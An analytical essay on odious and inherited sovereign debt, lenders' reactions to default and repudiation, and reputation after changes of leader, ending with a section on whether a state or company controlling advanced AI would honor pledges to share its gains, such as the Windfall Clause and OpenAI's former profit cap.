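If a bank lends money to a company's manager knowing that he will pocket it, no one expects the shareholders to repay the loan. Supporters of the odious-debt doctrine say that a dictator's lenders are like that bank. Cheng describes two tests for odious debt that the jurist Alexander Sack proposed in 1927. The loan must have gone against the state's interests, and the lenders must have known that the regime would use it that way. Other jurists added that the people must not have consented to the loan.

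The United States relied on similar reasoning in 1898, after driving Spain out of Cuba. Spain wanted someone else to take over the loans it had charged to the island. The Americans replied that the creditors "took the chances of the investment" from the beginning, and neither the United States nor Cuba ever assumed the debt, according to Probe International's *The Doctrine of Odious Debts*, a work that favors the doctrine. Thirty years earlier, the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution had declared the Confederacy's war debts void while affirming the Union's own, so a government can evidently refuse one kind of debt on principle and still commit to paying another.

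Under this argument, refusing to pay would also deter loans to future dictators. If lenders expected a dictator's successor to refuse his debts, they would charge the dictator much more interest, and he might not be able to borrow at all. A new government that pays its predecessor's loans would therefore make it cheaper for the next dictator to buy weapons. Missale considers this deterrent the main benefit of canceling odious debts and criticizes Lienau for overlooking it.

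Deciding which debts qualify is difficult. A loan that pays for a hospital frees tax money for the secret police, so lenders can rarely tell what they are financing. Human rights violations are also so widespread that, as Missale puts it, "most governments are a bit odious". He favors a proposal by the economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer, under which an international body would declare a regime illegitimate and only loans made after the declaration would lose protection. A successor could then refuse to repay those loans without looking dishonest, because lenders would expect even a scrupulous government to refuse. No such body exists, and governments have little desire to create one that might someday judge them.

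Cheng objects that the doctrine would cancel creditors' rights even where this unsettled markets or led lenders to deny a new government loans it badly needed. It would also leave in place ruinous contracts that are not loans, such as a long-term agreement to buy supplies at inflated prices. He finds that in practice states bargain rather than follow a rule that cancels a fallen regime's debts. They usually keep the contracts but soften the terms, much as Iraq's creditors did.

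### Whether lenders punish a principled refusal

A successor with a strong moral case for refusing a debt may still pay to protect its credit. In Missale's view, governments rarely repudiate debts because they expect severe punishment, while creditors will usually renegotiate with a government that pleads hardship. As with trade sanctions, it is hard to tell from the record whether the threat is real, because few governments have tested it.

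Lienau (2014), in *It's time we reconsidered the principle that states must always repay their sovereign debt*, argues that the danger of refusing to pay is much less certain than governments assume. Lenders can disagree about what a refusal means, and some may see good reason to lend to a government that has refused to pay a fallen regime's debts. Her main evidence comes from the years after the First World War, when American banks were trying to take business from Europe's established lenders.

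Lienau read the correspondence between banks and governments and found that new American banks were interested in lending to the Soviets, even though they had repudiated the Tsar's bonds. By Missale's summary of her book, the American government played a decisive part in stopping the banks. If so, the lack of loans is evidence of what Washington would allow, and much weaker evidence of what bankers thought of the repudiation. The usual account is that the Soviets shut themselves out of credit by repudiating the bonds. Lienau says economists reached this conclusion by looking only at which bonds came to market.

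Her other example is Costa Rica, where Federico Tinoco took power in 1917 and fell in 1919. The next government refused to honor a loan he had taken from the Royal Bank of Canada. Britain took up the bank's claim, and the two countries asked the American chief justice, William Howard Taft, to decide. Taft's 1923 decision contains the much-quoted rule that a nation's obligations survive a change of government. But he ruled for Costa Rica, because Tinoco's dealings had broken Costa Rican law and the bank had known that Tinoco wanted the money for himself. Lienau finds that American banks were interested in financing the new government despite its refusal.

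She argues that lenders became stricter after 1945 because the market changed. The World Bank, which relied on private investors for its own funds, insisted that borrowers settle old debts. In the 1970s commercial banks began lending in large syndicates, so they shared the risk of losses and had little reason to act separately. She thinks this explains why even revolutionary governments like Nicaragua's acknowledged their predecessors' debts.

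Lienau's evidence makes it hard to believe that lenders always react to repudiation in the same way, but it doesn't show that refusing to pay does a government little harm. A bank that is interested in lending may never make the loan, and the harm depends heavily on the interest rate it would have charged. A new lender may also prefer a borrower with no old creditors to pay, whatever it thinks of the principle. Costa Rica's case involved a small sum, and a respected judge had excused the refusal. Lienau limits her claim to times when lenders compete and are ideologically flexible.

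Records of the terms lenders offered would largely settle the matter. If American banks offered to lend to the Soviets at rates no higher than they charged similar countries that had honored their debts, the repudiation did little harm to Soviet credit. If they wanted twice the interest, the orthodox view is mostly right, even though some bankers were willing to do business.

Governments that refuse some debts and keep paying others offer a further test, because their general willingness to pay is not in doubt. Michigan was one such government, and Ecuador is a modern example. Gill notes that creditors reacted very differently to Ecuador's repudiation than to the Soviet one. In 2008 President Rafael Correa refused to pay two bond issues that he called illegitimate, though the country could afford them, and kept paying a third. The next year Ecuador bought back most of the refused bonds for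 about 35 cents on the dollar. It then borrowed heavily from China, and in 2014 it sold $2 billion of new bonds to foreign investors. This fits Lienau's account of competition between lenders, but Ecuador had also paid most of the old bondholders part of what it owed them before it sold the new bonds.

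## What bond-market data and experiments show

Economists have compared dozens of borrowers to find out whether lenders reward governments for repaying their debts. Political scientists have run experiments on whether people judge a new leader by a predecessor's record.

### Whether lenders reward payment

Tomz (2007) studied three centuries of lending to governments, using archives in nine countries. In his theory, lenders know little about a first-time borrower and revise their opinion of any borrower that acts unexpectedly. He found that reputations guided lending and repayment consistently throughout the period. He found little evidence that creditors enforced payment by threatening force, imposing trade sanctions or agreeing to cut off defaulters, though he wrote before American courts blocked Argentina's payments to its other bondholders.

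Suppose that in ordinary years reliable borrowers default 2 percent of the time and unreliable ones 20 percent, and that a newcomer is equally likely to be either. If safe loans earn 5 percent and lenders recover nothing after a default, they charge the newcomer 18 percent interest. After the newcomer has paid for ten ordinary years, lenders are 88 percent sure it is reliable and charge 9.5 percent.

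Now suppose that in a depression 30 percent of reliable borrowers and 90 percent of unreliable ones default. A newcomer that pays in such a year leaves lenders 87.5 percent sure that it is reliable, so one payment in a depression raises their confidence almost as much as ten in ordinary years. A default in a depression leaves them 25 percent sure that the borrower is reliable, compared with 9 percent after a default in an ordinary year.

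Two studies from 1989, one by Jorgensen and Sachs and one by Lindert and Morton, found that countries that kept paying through the 1930s gained little over those that defaulted, whereas this reasoning implies a large gain. Lindert and Morton concluded that investors "seem to pay little attention to the past repayment record of borrowing governments".

A defender of Tomz can reply that hardly any lenders were left to reward the countries that had paid. Private lending to Latin America did not revive on a large scale until the 1970s, when the record was forty years old and most of the governments had changed several times. The 1989 studies are good evidence that paying in the 1930s was a poor investment, but weaker evidence that lenders ignore a government's recent record.

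More recent defaults did raise borrowing costs, but only briefly. *To Pay the Piper* (Catão and Mano, 2015) reports that studies of emerging markets in the 1990s and 2000s found that defaulters paid up to 4 percentage points more interest, on average, when they began to borrow again. This premium almost disappeared within two years. Catão and Mano point out that most governments try hard to avoid default, which is odd if the penalty is so mild.

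### How much the creditors lost

Most of these studies recorded only whether a country had defaulted. *Sovereign Defaults* (Cruces and Trebesch, 2011) instead measured how much creditors lost in 180 settlements that 68 countries reached with foreign banks and bondholders between 1978 and 2010.

Their haircut compares the value of the new debt with the value of the old, after discounting both at the interest rate the country faced just after the exchange:

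haircut = 1 − (value of new debt / value of old debt).

Suppose a government owes $100 in two years and persuades its creditors to accept payment in ten years instead. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the old promise was worth $83 and the new one is worth $39, so the creditors' loss, or haircut, is 53 percent even though the government still owes $100. Many investors compare the new debt's value with the old debt's face value, which would make the haircut 61 percent.

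The average haircut was 37 percent, but individual haircuts ranged from almost nothing to more than 90 percent. The average was 24 percent when governments only postponed payment and 65 percent when they also cut the face value. American companies that restructured their debts between 1982 and 2005 imposed an average haircut of 64 percent. Lenders to governments therefore lost less on average than lenders to companies, even though courts can enforce company debts.

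Cruces and Trebesch used monthly data on 47 countries from 1993 to 2010 to see what happened after debt restructurings. They measured each country's spread, which is how much more interest its dollar bonds paid than US government bonds. When they recorded only whether a country had restructured, they got the familiar result. The spread was 2.6 percentage points higher in the first year after restructuring and 1.5 points higher in the second, with no clear effect after that.

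The effect lasted longer when measured by the size of the haircut. A 40 percent haircut was associated with a spread 2.7 percentage points higher in the first year and 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth. In the strictest test, which also controlled for debt, credit ratings and political risk, an average settlement had no clear effect after the first year. But a haircut 22 percentage points larger was associated with a spread 1.1 points higher in years four and five and 1.6 points higher in years six and seven.

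The penalty grows over time, whereas we would expect it to be strongest at the start if lenders were angry or frightened. The delay might instead mean that governments that impose large haircuts tend to get into trouble again a few years later.

Countries that imposed large haircuts also took longer to return to the market. After 67 settlements that ended a default for at least four years, countries waited an average of 2.3 years for new foreign credit if the haircut was below 30 percent and 6.1 years if it was above. More than half of those with haircuts above 60 percent were still shut out after ten years. These waits are counted from the settlement, so they exclude the years in default.

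Some of this gap must reflect poverty. In 23 settlements that donors helped pay for, mostly in very poor countries, the average haircut was 87 percent, and those countries would have struggled to borrow anyway. But the result was similar without the poorest countries. With controls for income, debt and credit ratings, a haircut 30 percentage points larger went with a 51 percent lower chance of returning in any given year. If a country with a modest haircut had a 30 percent chance of returning each year, it would have a 17 percent chance of still being shut out after five years. With a haircut 30 points larger, its chance of still being shut out would be about 45 percent.

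Even so, a larger haircut may save a government more than it costs. Suppose a government owes $100 billion and imposes a haircut of 60 percent instead of 38, which saves it an extra $22 billion. It then sells $10 billion of ten-year bonds every year for seven years and pays 1.5 percentage points more interest on all of them. The extra interest comes to $10.5 billion, less than half of what it saved. Being shut out of bond markets could cost much more, depending on how badly the government needs to borrow. Cruces and Trebesch warn that their results do not mean a country in default should seek the smallest possible haircut.

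They also say they can't tell whether they observed punishment, reputation or neither. Governments that impose large haircuts may also treat creditors harshly, and Buchheit, Chabert and colleagues (2019), in *How to Restructure Sovereign Debt*, think the lasting damage may well depend on whether investors believe the government behaved fairly and professionally. If so, a new government that explained its finances openly might suffer less lasting damage from a large haircut than these averages suggest.

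### What lenders learn before a default

If large haircuts are mainly a symptom of bad government, lenders should be able to detect the problem before a default. In Fourakis's model they do, because irresponsible governments run up debt for several years before defaulting. Fourakis also used the price of default insurance in 78 countries from 2010 to 2019 to test whether real investors learn from government budgets. This insurance costs more when investors think default is more likely, so its price gives an estimate of the risk in each future year.

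An unexpectedly large deficit adds to the debt, which in itself raises the risk of default. To separate this effect from what investors learn about the government, Fourakis controlled for changes in the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of each country's debt, deficit, growth and inflation. A deficit that exceeded the forecast by 1 percent of national income still raised the estimated odds of a future default by about 2 percent. Unexpected inflation had a similar effect, but unexpectedly slow growth did not. Governments have more control over deficits and inflation than over growth, so this pattern suggests that investors were judging the government as well as the economy.

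The effect was small. For the riskiest fifth of countries, the same deficit surprise raised the yearly chance of default by about 0.14 percentage points. Fourakis had to drop countries from the data while they were in default or restructuring, so this test can't compare the damage from overborrowing with that from default. The finding that overborrowing causes most of the damage comes from the model.

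Fourakis built the model to reproduce the pattern of haircuts and later spreads that Cruces and Trebesch had found, so it offers an explanation of their result but doesn't independently confirm it. The model did pass one test that Fourakis had not built into it, when a measure of reputation calculated from countries' actual borrowing helped to predict their spreads.

If the explanation is right, lenders learn more about a borrower from why it needed a haircut than from the haircut itself. In the model, about 98 percent of countries with high spreads in normal times have irresponsible governments, and debt relief only delays their next crisis by two or three years. After a disaster on the scale of the Covid pandemic, relief helps for up to a decade, because responsible governments also have to borrow heavily then. A successor that inherits war debts might therefore impose a large haircut without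 looking reckless. But Fourakis assumes, for simplicity, that a visibly new government has the same character as the old one, so the model doesn't cover how lenders would judge such a successor.

### Games in which teams replace their leaders

McGillivray and Smith (2008), in *Punishing the Prince*, tested whether a bad record follows a team or its leader. Volunteers at New York University played a game in two teams of three. In each round, the two leaders chose whether to cooperate or cheat. Every player earned 60 cents if both leaders cooperated and 40 cents if both cheated. If only one leader cheated, each member of that team earned a dollar and each member of the other team earned 20 cents.

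Each leader also received $1.50 a round for holding office. Every fourth round, one member of each team, the voter, could replace the leader with the third member, at a cost of 5 cents, 20 cents or $2. The players sat at computers and did not know who was on which team. Eleven pairs of teams played at least 40 rounds each.

The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would cheat in the next round.

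| What happened in the last round | No leader replaced | Own leader replaced | Other team's leader replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both teams cooperated | 8% | 37% | 29% |
| Only the other team cheated | 52% | 87% | 28% |
| Only the own team cheated | 49% | 20% | 80% |
| Both teams cheated | 92% | 72% | 78% |

When one team had cooperated and the other had cheated, the cooperating team cheated in the next round 52 percent of the time if the other team's leader stayed in office, and 28 percent of the time if a new leader took over. The second figure is almost the same as the 29 percent in the row above, where the replaced leader had cooperated. New leaders therefore seem to have started with a nearly clean record, which helped a team whose previous leader had cheated but lost the trust that a cooperative leader had built up. Changing leaders did much less to clear the record when both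 teams had been cheating.

After rounds in which the teams failed to cooperate, voters also replaced more leaders when doing so cost less, removing 48 percent at a cost of 5 cents and 16 percent at a cost of $2. They did not seem to distinguish leaders who had cheated from leaders whom the other side had cheated. A successor may therefore come to power because relations broke down, whoever was to blame.

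These results are suggestive, but the experiment was small. Voters replaced leaders only 63 times, and the table divides those changes among eight cells. Voters also chose when to replace a leader, so teams that did may have differed from teams that didn't. One voter changed leaders out of fairness, so that someone else could collect the $1.50. The replaced leader became the challenger and could return to office, so some "new" leaders had cheated in an earlier term.

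The larger problem with applying this experiment to inherited debt is that the new leader inherited only a reputation, and nobody was expecting the team to repay what its last leader had taken.

### Bond prices when a leader leaves

McGillivray and Smith also looked for this pattern in bond prices. They used indices for 70 countries that track the value of holding a government's bonds, and scored each country from 0 to 1 by how broad a group of supporters its leader needed to stay in power. Leaders who depend on a small group are hard to remove, and the theory of leader-specific punishment predicts that their removal should matter most to lenders.

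From 1824 to 2003, governments that needed the broadest support were in default on foreign-currency bonds in 4 percent of years, compared with 7 to 12 percent for other governments. This fits the idea that leaders who are easy to remove try harder to pay, though countries with such governments are also richer on average.

Changes of leader had little effect on bond prices in countries at the top of the scale. At the bottom, the effect depended on whether the bonds had crashed under the old leader. In the month of the change, an index standing at 100 fell to about 83 if they had never crashed and rose to about 105 if they had. In an ordinary month without a new leader, it would have reached about 101.

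The rise to 105 is weaker evidence of forgiveness than it looks. McGillivray and Smith lacked exact dates for defaults, so they counted any monthly price fall of 10 percent or more as one, and they concede that some of these falls had other causes. Prices also often recover after a crash. Isolating the effect of the new leader would require comparing these bonds with crashed bonds whose governments stayed in office, but McGillivray and Smith's regression includes no separate term for those.

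The data on hard-to-remove leaders are also thin. When McGillivray and Smith added a full set of economic controls to an earlier version of the test, only seven changes of leader remained in countries that scored 0.5 or below, and the effect of a new leader disappeared. They therefore describe the evidence as preliminary.

Even if the rise is genuine, it would not by itself restore a country's credit after a default. For a bond whose price moves about 5 percent when its yield changes by one percentage point, a 4 percent gain beyond the usual monthly rise means the yield fell by about 0.8 percentage points. In Cruces and Trebesch's data, a 40 percent haircut was associated with a spread 2.7 percentage points higher in the year after the settlement. So lenders could welcome a defaulter's departure and still charge the country more than its neighbors.

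Cruces and Trebesch also found that large haircuts still predicted higher spreads when they controlled for changes of government. This suggests that the country keeps some of the bad record, but the test is incomplete. The control accounts only for whether new governments generally pay more or less than old ones. Testing whether a successor escapes its predecessor's record would require checking whether a haircut's effect shrinks once the government that imposed it has gone.

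Brooks, Cunha and Mosley (2019), in *Elections, Ideology and Experience?*, argue that neither elections nor victories by the left systematically change what governments pay to borrow, despite some dramatic exceptions. A new party can bring a new attitude to debt, but lenders may think that a finance ministry, a central bank and the prospect of the next election constrain whoever wins.

George Peabody was a banker who had sold many of the bonds on which American states defaulted in the 1840s. He helped organize campaigns against the defaulters, and voters removed many of the legislators who had supported default. McGillivray and Smith present this as evidence that replacing leaders restores credit. But several of those states also resumed payment, as Peabody and his clients wanted the new legislators to do.

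### Whether people blame the leader or the country

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly choose which respondents read about a new leader. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), describes two such experiments. In the first, 1,804 people in the United States read about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. Some read that A had stood firm in earlier crises, and others that it had backed down. The researchers also varied whether A's current leader had been in charge during those crises and how much control that leader had over foreign policy.

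On average, respondents put the chance that A would stand firm at 80 percent if it had done so before and 35 percent if it hadn't. When A's leader had complete control, A's past behavior changed the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader had been in charge then and 28 points if a different one had. So more than half of the effect of reputation remained after a change of leader. When the leader had very little control, a change of leader made less difference. A second experiment, about a confrontation between the United States and Iran, produced the same pattern with smaller effects for leaders.

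These respondents judged a new leader by the earlier record much more readily than the players in New York did. This is likely because teams in the game had no institutions, so players could judge a team only by its leader's choices. Renshon and colleagues argue that people attach a reputation to whoever has the most influence over a decision, which would explain both results. They expect institutions to matter more in areas such as monetary policy, where democracies limit their leaders' freedom. Most democracies probably limit their leaders' freedom over debt repayment too, but a dictator may decide alone whether to pay.

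The surveys are about courage in military crises, and the respondents were members of the public who earned at most a dollar. A bond investor has more information and more to lose. Still, other research is consistent with their results. According to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, scholars increasingly agree that both states and leaders have reputations. Another survey experiment, in *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, found that a state's reputation combines with a new leader's own statements and actions to affect how people judge that leader. A successor could therefore inherit a bad reputation and still improve it through its own conduct.

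### From a new leader to a new regime

In the surveys, a country's reputation covers everything that stays the same when its leader changes, such as its parties, laws and army. A revolution can replace these too. By the reasoning of Renshon and colleagues, a revolution that did so should also erase most of the old reputation, provided outsiders could see how much had changed. They also expect a country to keep its reputation when successive leaders come from similar backgrounds, which is least likely after a revolution.

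But a revolutionary government that lenders treat as a newcomer would still have the reason to settle old debts that the signaling model describes. In the example based on Tomz's theory, a newcomer pays 18 percent interest, while a proven borrower pays 9.5 percent.

The market data can hardly test this because they include so few new regimes. Cruces and Trebesch could follow spreads after only 27 settlements. Two of the clearest cases involving a fallen regime's debts, Serbia and Montenegro's settlement in 2004 and Iraq's in 2006, had two of the three largest haircuts. The study would understate how much a large haircut usually raises later spreads if lenders excused both countries because their dictators had gone, and overstate it if the upheaval frightened lenders. The study also left out every negotiation that ended without a settlement, so it can't show what happens to a government that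 permanently refuses to settle.

Governments that pay also differ from those that don't, and the usual statistical correction works badly for revolutions. Cruces and Trebesch compared each country's spread with its own spread at other times, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as weak courts or a history of instability. But a revolution may change those traits. If a country's spread falls after a new regime settles its debts, this method can't separate the effect of the settlement from the effect of better courts.

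Two changes to McGillivray and Smith's game could make it a closer test of whether new leaders honor inherited debts. The experimenters could replace leaders at random. They could also have a new leader inherit money that the last one had taken from the other team and choose whether to return all, part or none of it. The other team's next move would show how much it valued repayment from a leader who had not taken the money.

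## Would a state or company in control of advanced AI keep an earlier pledge to share?

Companies that build AI have promised to share the gains if AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy. Researchers have also proposed that rival powers promise each other part of whatever the winner gets. A sharing pledge resembles a sovereign debt because it falls due when there may be nobody who can force the AI's controller to pay. But its intended beneficiaries have usually lent the controller nothing, so they can't threaten to refuse it another loan.

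### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits became enormous. They suggested a rough threshold of 1 percent of the world's annual economic output. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion.

A company has the most reason to promise to share a windfall when the windfall seems unlikely, because the promise then has a low expected cost. If a company signing in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 on, the expected cost would be about $650 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. At a 50 percent chance, it would be $32 billion.

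O'Keefe and colleagues think signing could still be worthwhile, because a company would win goodwill from employees, customers and governments years before it owed anything. But because the goodwill comes first, an unreliable company would gladly sign too, so signing is weak evidence that a company will pay. The Soviets similarly wanted new loans before they paid on the Tsar's bonds.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies racing to build transformative AI. It finds that companies gain by joining a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions and rarely wish to withdraw, even after learning each other's capabilities. This is encouraging, but a company that knows its rivals' capabilities may still lose to them, and one that has already won has much more to gain by withdrawing.

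Courts might not stop a company from breaking its pledge. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, argues that a company on the verge of a windfall would usually find it cheaper to break the contract. Keeping it would certainly cost the company, say, 10 percent of its later profits above the threshold, while a court might award that much, less, or nothing for a breach. English judges disregard losses they consider "remote speculation", and a claim that one company is about to earn 1 percent of world output may sound like speculation until it happens.

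The company could also sell its AI to a buyer that had not signed the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the company would gain nothing, because the sale price would count as profit. That is true if it sells after the AI has succeeded, but it could gain by selling earlier. Suppose the pledge covers only profits above $1.2 trillion, and a company has a one-in-ten chance of building AI worth $5 trillion. It might sell its research for $500 billion, which is below the threshold, and the buyer would owe nothing if the AI succeeded. An English court would not undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith.

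A winner might even be strong enough to ignore the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the recipients a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help them in court, but concede the danger would remain.

### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

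OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm that would cap investors' returns (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and everything above the investors' and employees' caps would belong to the nonprofit, which also controlled the business. In the same announcement, OpenAI reserved the right to update this structure "as the world changes".

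OpenAI dropped the cap before any windfall could test it. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares. By then it had reportedly promised investors in a $6.6 billion round that it would remove the cap within two years, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*. The investment company SoftBank could also have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

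In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) gave a further reason, saying that the cap had suited a world in which one company might dominate, but that there were now many strong competitors. That may be true, but a cap costs investors little in a competitive market, where returns above 100 times are unlikely, and matters most if one company does dominate.

The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of the company. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

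Whether the public lost by this depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, while a 26 percent stake would give it $260 billion. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, against $2.6 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the extra shares added. The stake is better for the nonprofit at any value below about $1.35 trillion, but the nonprofit gave up most of its claim in the extreme outcomes that the caps were meant for.

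As in a debt settlement, the nonprofit traded a large, doubtful claim for a smaller one that it was more likely to collect. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) emphasized that the Foundation would have major resources before such AI arrived, and announced that it would start by committing $25 billion to health research and protection against AI's risks. A tax filing listed holdings of $167 billion at the end of 2025 and grants of $41 million for the year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The small grant total is weak evidence about future giving, because the Foundation began the year with only $14 million and received its stake in late October.

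Unlike creditors in a settlement, the people the cap was meant to benefit never voted on the exchange. Instead, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated on the public's behalf for nearly a year. OpenAI says it decided to leave the nonprofit in control after talking to them, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the attorneys general also obtained safety commitments, including a veto for the nonprofit over new models. Elon Musk, a co-founder, achieved less by suing to undo the conversion. A judge dismissed his case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed it too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

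The need for new money gave governments in the debt cases a reason to honor old promises, but it gave OpenAI a reason to weaken one, because the new investors would receive what the nonprofit gave up. Like the American Congress in 1790, OpenAI took care of a partner it still needed. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most valuable work.

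Ownership may soon change further. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, a week after its rival Anthropic disclosed that it was also moving toward a public sale. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI should be widely distributed, not controlled by a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). His statement does not bind a later chief executive or the new shareholders.

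### When someone else ends up in control

A new government takes over the same state that made the promise, but control of advanced AI could pass to someone with no connection to the pledge. If a rival company had developed advanced AI first while OpenAI's profit caps were still in force, the caps would have applied only to what OpenAI earned. A rival that honored OpenAI's promise would be taking on an obligation the law didn't impose, as Hamilton did when he had the federal government assume the states' debts. Hamilton did this partly to win over creditors and organize taxes, and a company with enormous profits would have little need to do either.

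A government that nationalized the winning company would be closer to an ordinary successor, since it would have taken over the signer's business. But it could change the law that made the contract binding. It could also argue that it already served the public, and share the benefits only within its own borders. A pledge by an American company to benefit humanity might become a program for American citizens.

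Every state or company that might gain control of advanced AI could make the same pledge to share, so that it binds whichever one succeeds. This would require a deal between rivals.

### Why rivals might agree before they know who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains why both sides could want such a deal. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage during an "intelligence explosion", when AI very rapidly improves AI. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, but they could agree beforehand to take 5,000 each.

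On average, the gamble gives each side about as many units as the deal. But a power may care much less about going from 5,000 units to 10,000 than about going from 10 to 5,000. Forethought represents this with logarithmic utility, u(r) = log₁₀ r, under which every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. Having 10,000 units is then worth 4, 5,000 is worth 3.70, and 1 is worth 0. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as 100 units for certain, so the deal's 5,000 units are fifty times what each side would need to accept.

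A deal becomes harder to reach once one power pulls ahead. If a power's chance of winning is p, its gamble is worth 4p and an even split is worth 3.70, so it prefers the split only while p is below about 92.5 percent. At 99 percent, it would demand about 91 percent of the resources.

Forethought measures the gain from a deal by what is left after each side receives as much as its gamble is worth to it:

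surplus = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

The surplus is 9,800 units at even odds and 6,016 when one side has a 90 percent chance. Suppose the odds are even today, and both sides know that next year's news will give one of them a 90 percent chance. If they wait for the news, they lose 3,784 units. Forethought shows that, on these assumptions, waiting reduces the expected surplus whatever the odds are now.

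People also have reason to wait, because they would otherwise be dividing the future before they understood it. Forethought suggests clauses that void a deal if a party seriously misjudged it. Such a clause would protect against foolish deals, but it would also give the winner an excuse to leave a sensible one.

Forethought concedes that an early deal may not hold. States keep many treaties because they fear sanctions or damage to their reputation. These fears would not deter a state that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking the deal, because nobody could then impose sanctions on it and it would no longer need anyone's trust.

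### How much risk would deter a breach

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much risk would make a controller keep the deal, though Forethought uses them only to ask whether rivals would agree to one. Suppose one side is now ahead and can either hand over half or try to keep everything. Let r be the chance that the attempt fails and leaves that side with 1 unit.

With logarithmic utility, breaking the deal is worth 4(1 − r) and keeping it is worth 3.70, so the controller keeps the deal if r is above about 7.5 percent. With linear utility, which values every unit equally, the controller gets 10,000(1 − r) + r on average from breaking the deal and 5,000 from keeping it, so it keeps the deal only if r is above about 50 percent.

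Smaller pledges need much less risk to support them:

| Share the controller promised to give away | Risk needed with logarithmic utility | Risk needed with linear utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.1 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 7.5 percent | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | 25 percent | 90 percent |

Two changes to the example would make a breach more tempting. If a failed breach left the controller with 1,000 units instead of 1, a controller with logarithmic utility would keep an even split only if a breach had at least a 30 percent risk of failing. A small chance of ruin can therefore deter it more than a large chance of a moderate loss. If the controller instead thought there was a 10 percent chance that the other side would later use its half to overpower it, the risk of failure needed to deter a breach would rise from 7.5 to about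 17 percent.

It is uncertain whether a controller's utility would be closer to logarithmic or linear. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and rich might resemble the logarithmic case, since half of an enormous sum would be enough for that. A government that wanted to spread its ideology as widely as possible, or a company whose shareholders wanted every extra dollar, would be closer to the linear case.

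A complete decisive strategic advantage would make r zero by definition, and then neither kind of controller would keep even the smallest pledge out of self-interest. The choice therefore depends on how sure a controller is that it has one. Being 90 percent sure isn't enough for a controller with logarithmic utility to break a pledge to split evenly, but it is more than enough for one with linear utility.

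### Which of the debtors' incentives would remain

Nobody has yet controlled AI of this kind, so applying the debt cases to it is a matter of inference.

The wish to borrow again is probably the weakest of the incentives, because a controller whose AI could produce most of what it wanted would have little use for credit. Before that point, AI companies need a great deal of capital, and OpenAI has said it may eventually need trillions of dollars. But investors care about promises made to them, and they have no obvious reason to punish a company for breaking a promise to the public. OpenAI's investors wanted it to give up a promise of that kind.

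Linkage looks more promising while other people still hold things the controller needs, which might include chips, electricity, land, raw materials or a government's permission to operate. The attorneys general had such leverage in 2025 because OpenAI wanted to complete its restructuring without a court fight. They have since said they will keep watching, and Delaware's attorney general pointed out that her office is willing to sue, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. A court order would matter much more to a company that depends on American customers and banks than to one that could ignore American courts.

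In the bargaining model of debt, creditors can collect no more than the value of the damage they can threaten. Suppose other countries could cut off goods worth $2 trillion a year to a controller of advanced AI, and its pledge cost $3 trillion a year. It would pay at most $2 trillion, and less as its AI learned to replace those goods. France got Russia to settle its inherited debts when Russia wanted entry to the French market and the Paris Club. Similarly, a company could be required to start sharing its AI's benefits before it gets the permits and chips it needs, since it may need nothing from others afterwards.

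Domestic supporters could also hold a controller to its pledge if they stood to lose from a breach. When foreigners and citizens hold the same bonds, a government has trouble defaulting on the foreigners alone. The OpenAI Foundation now owns the same kind of shares as the company's employees and investors, so a controller would find it harder to cheat the Foundation without cheating them too. This is an advantage over the old profit cap, which set the nonprofit's interests against the investors'. The shared ownership would matter less if the controller no longer needed employees or investors. A government that could replace its soldiers, officials and taxpayers with AI would depend on far fewer people than any debtor in the historical cases.

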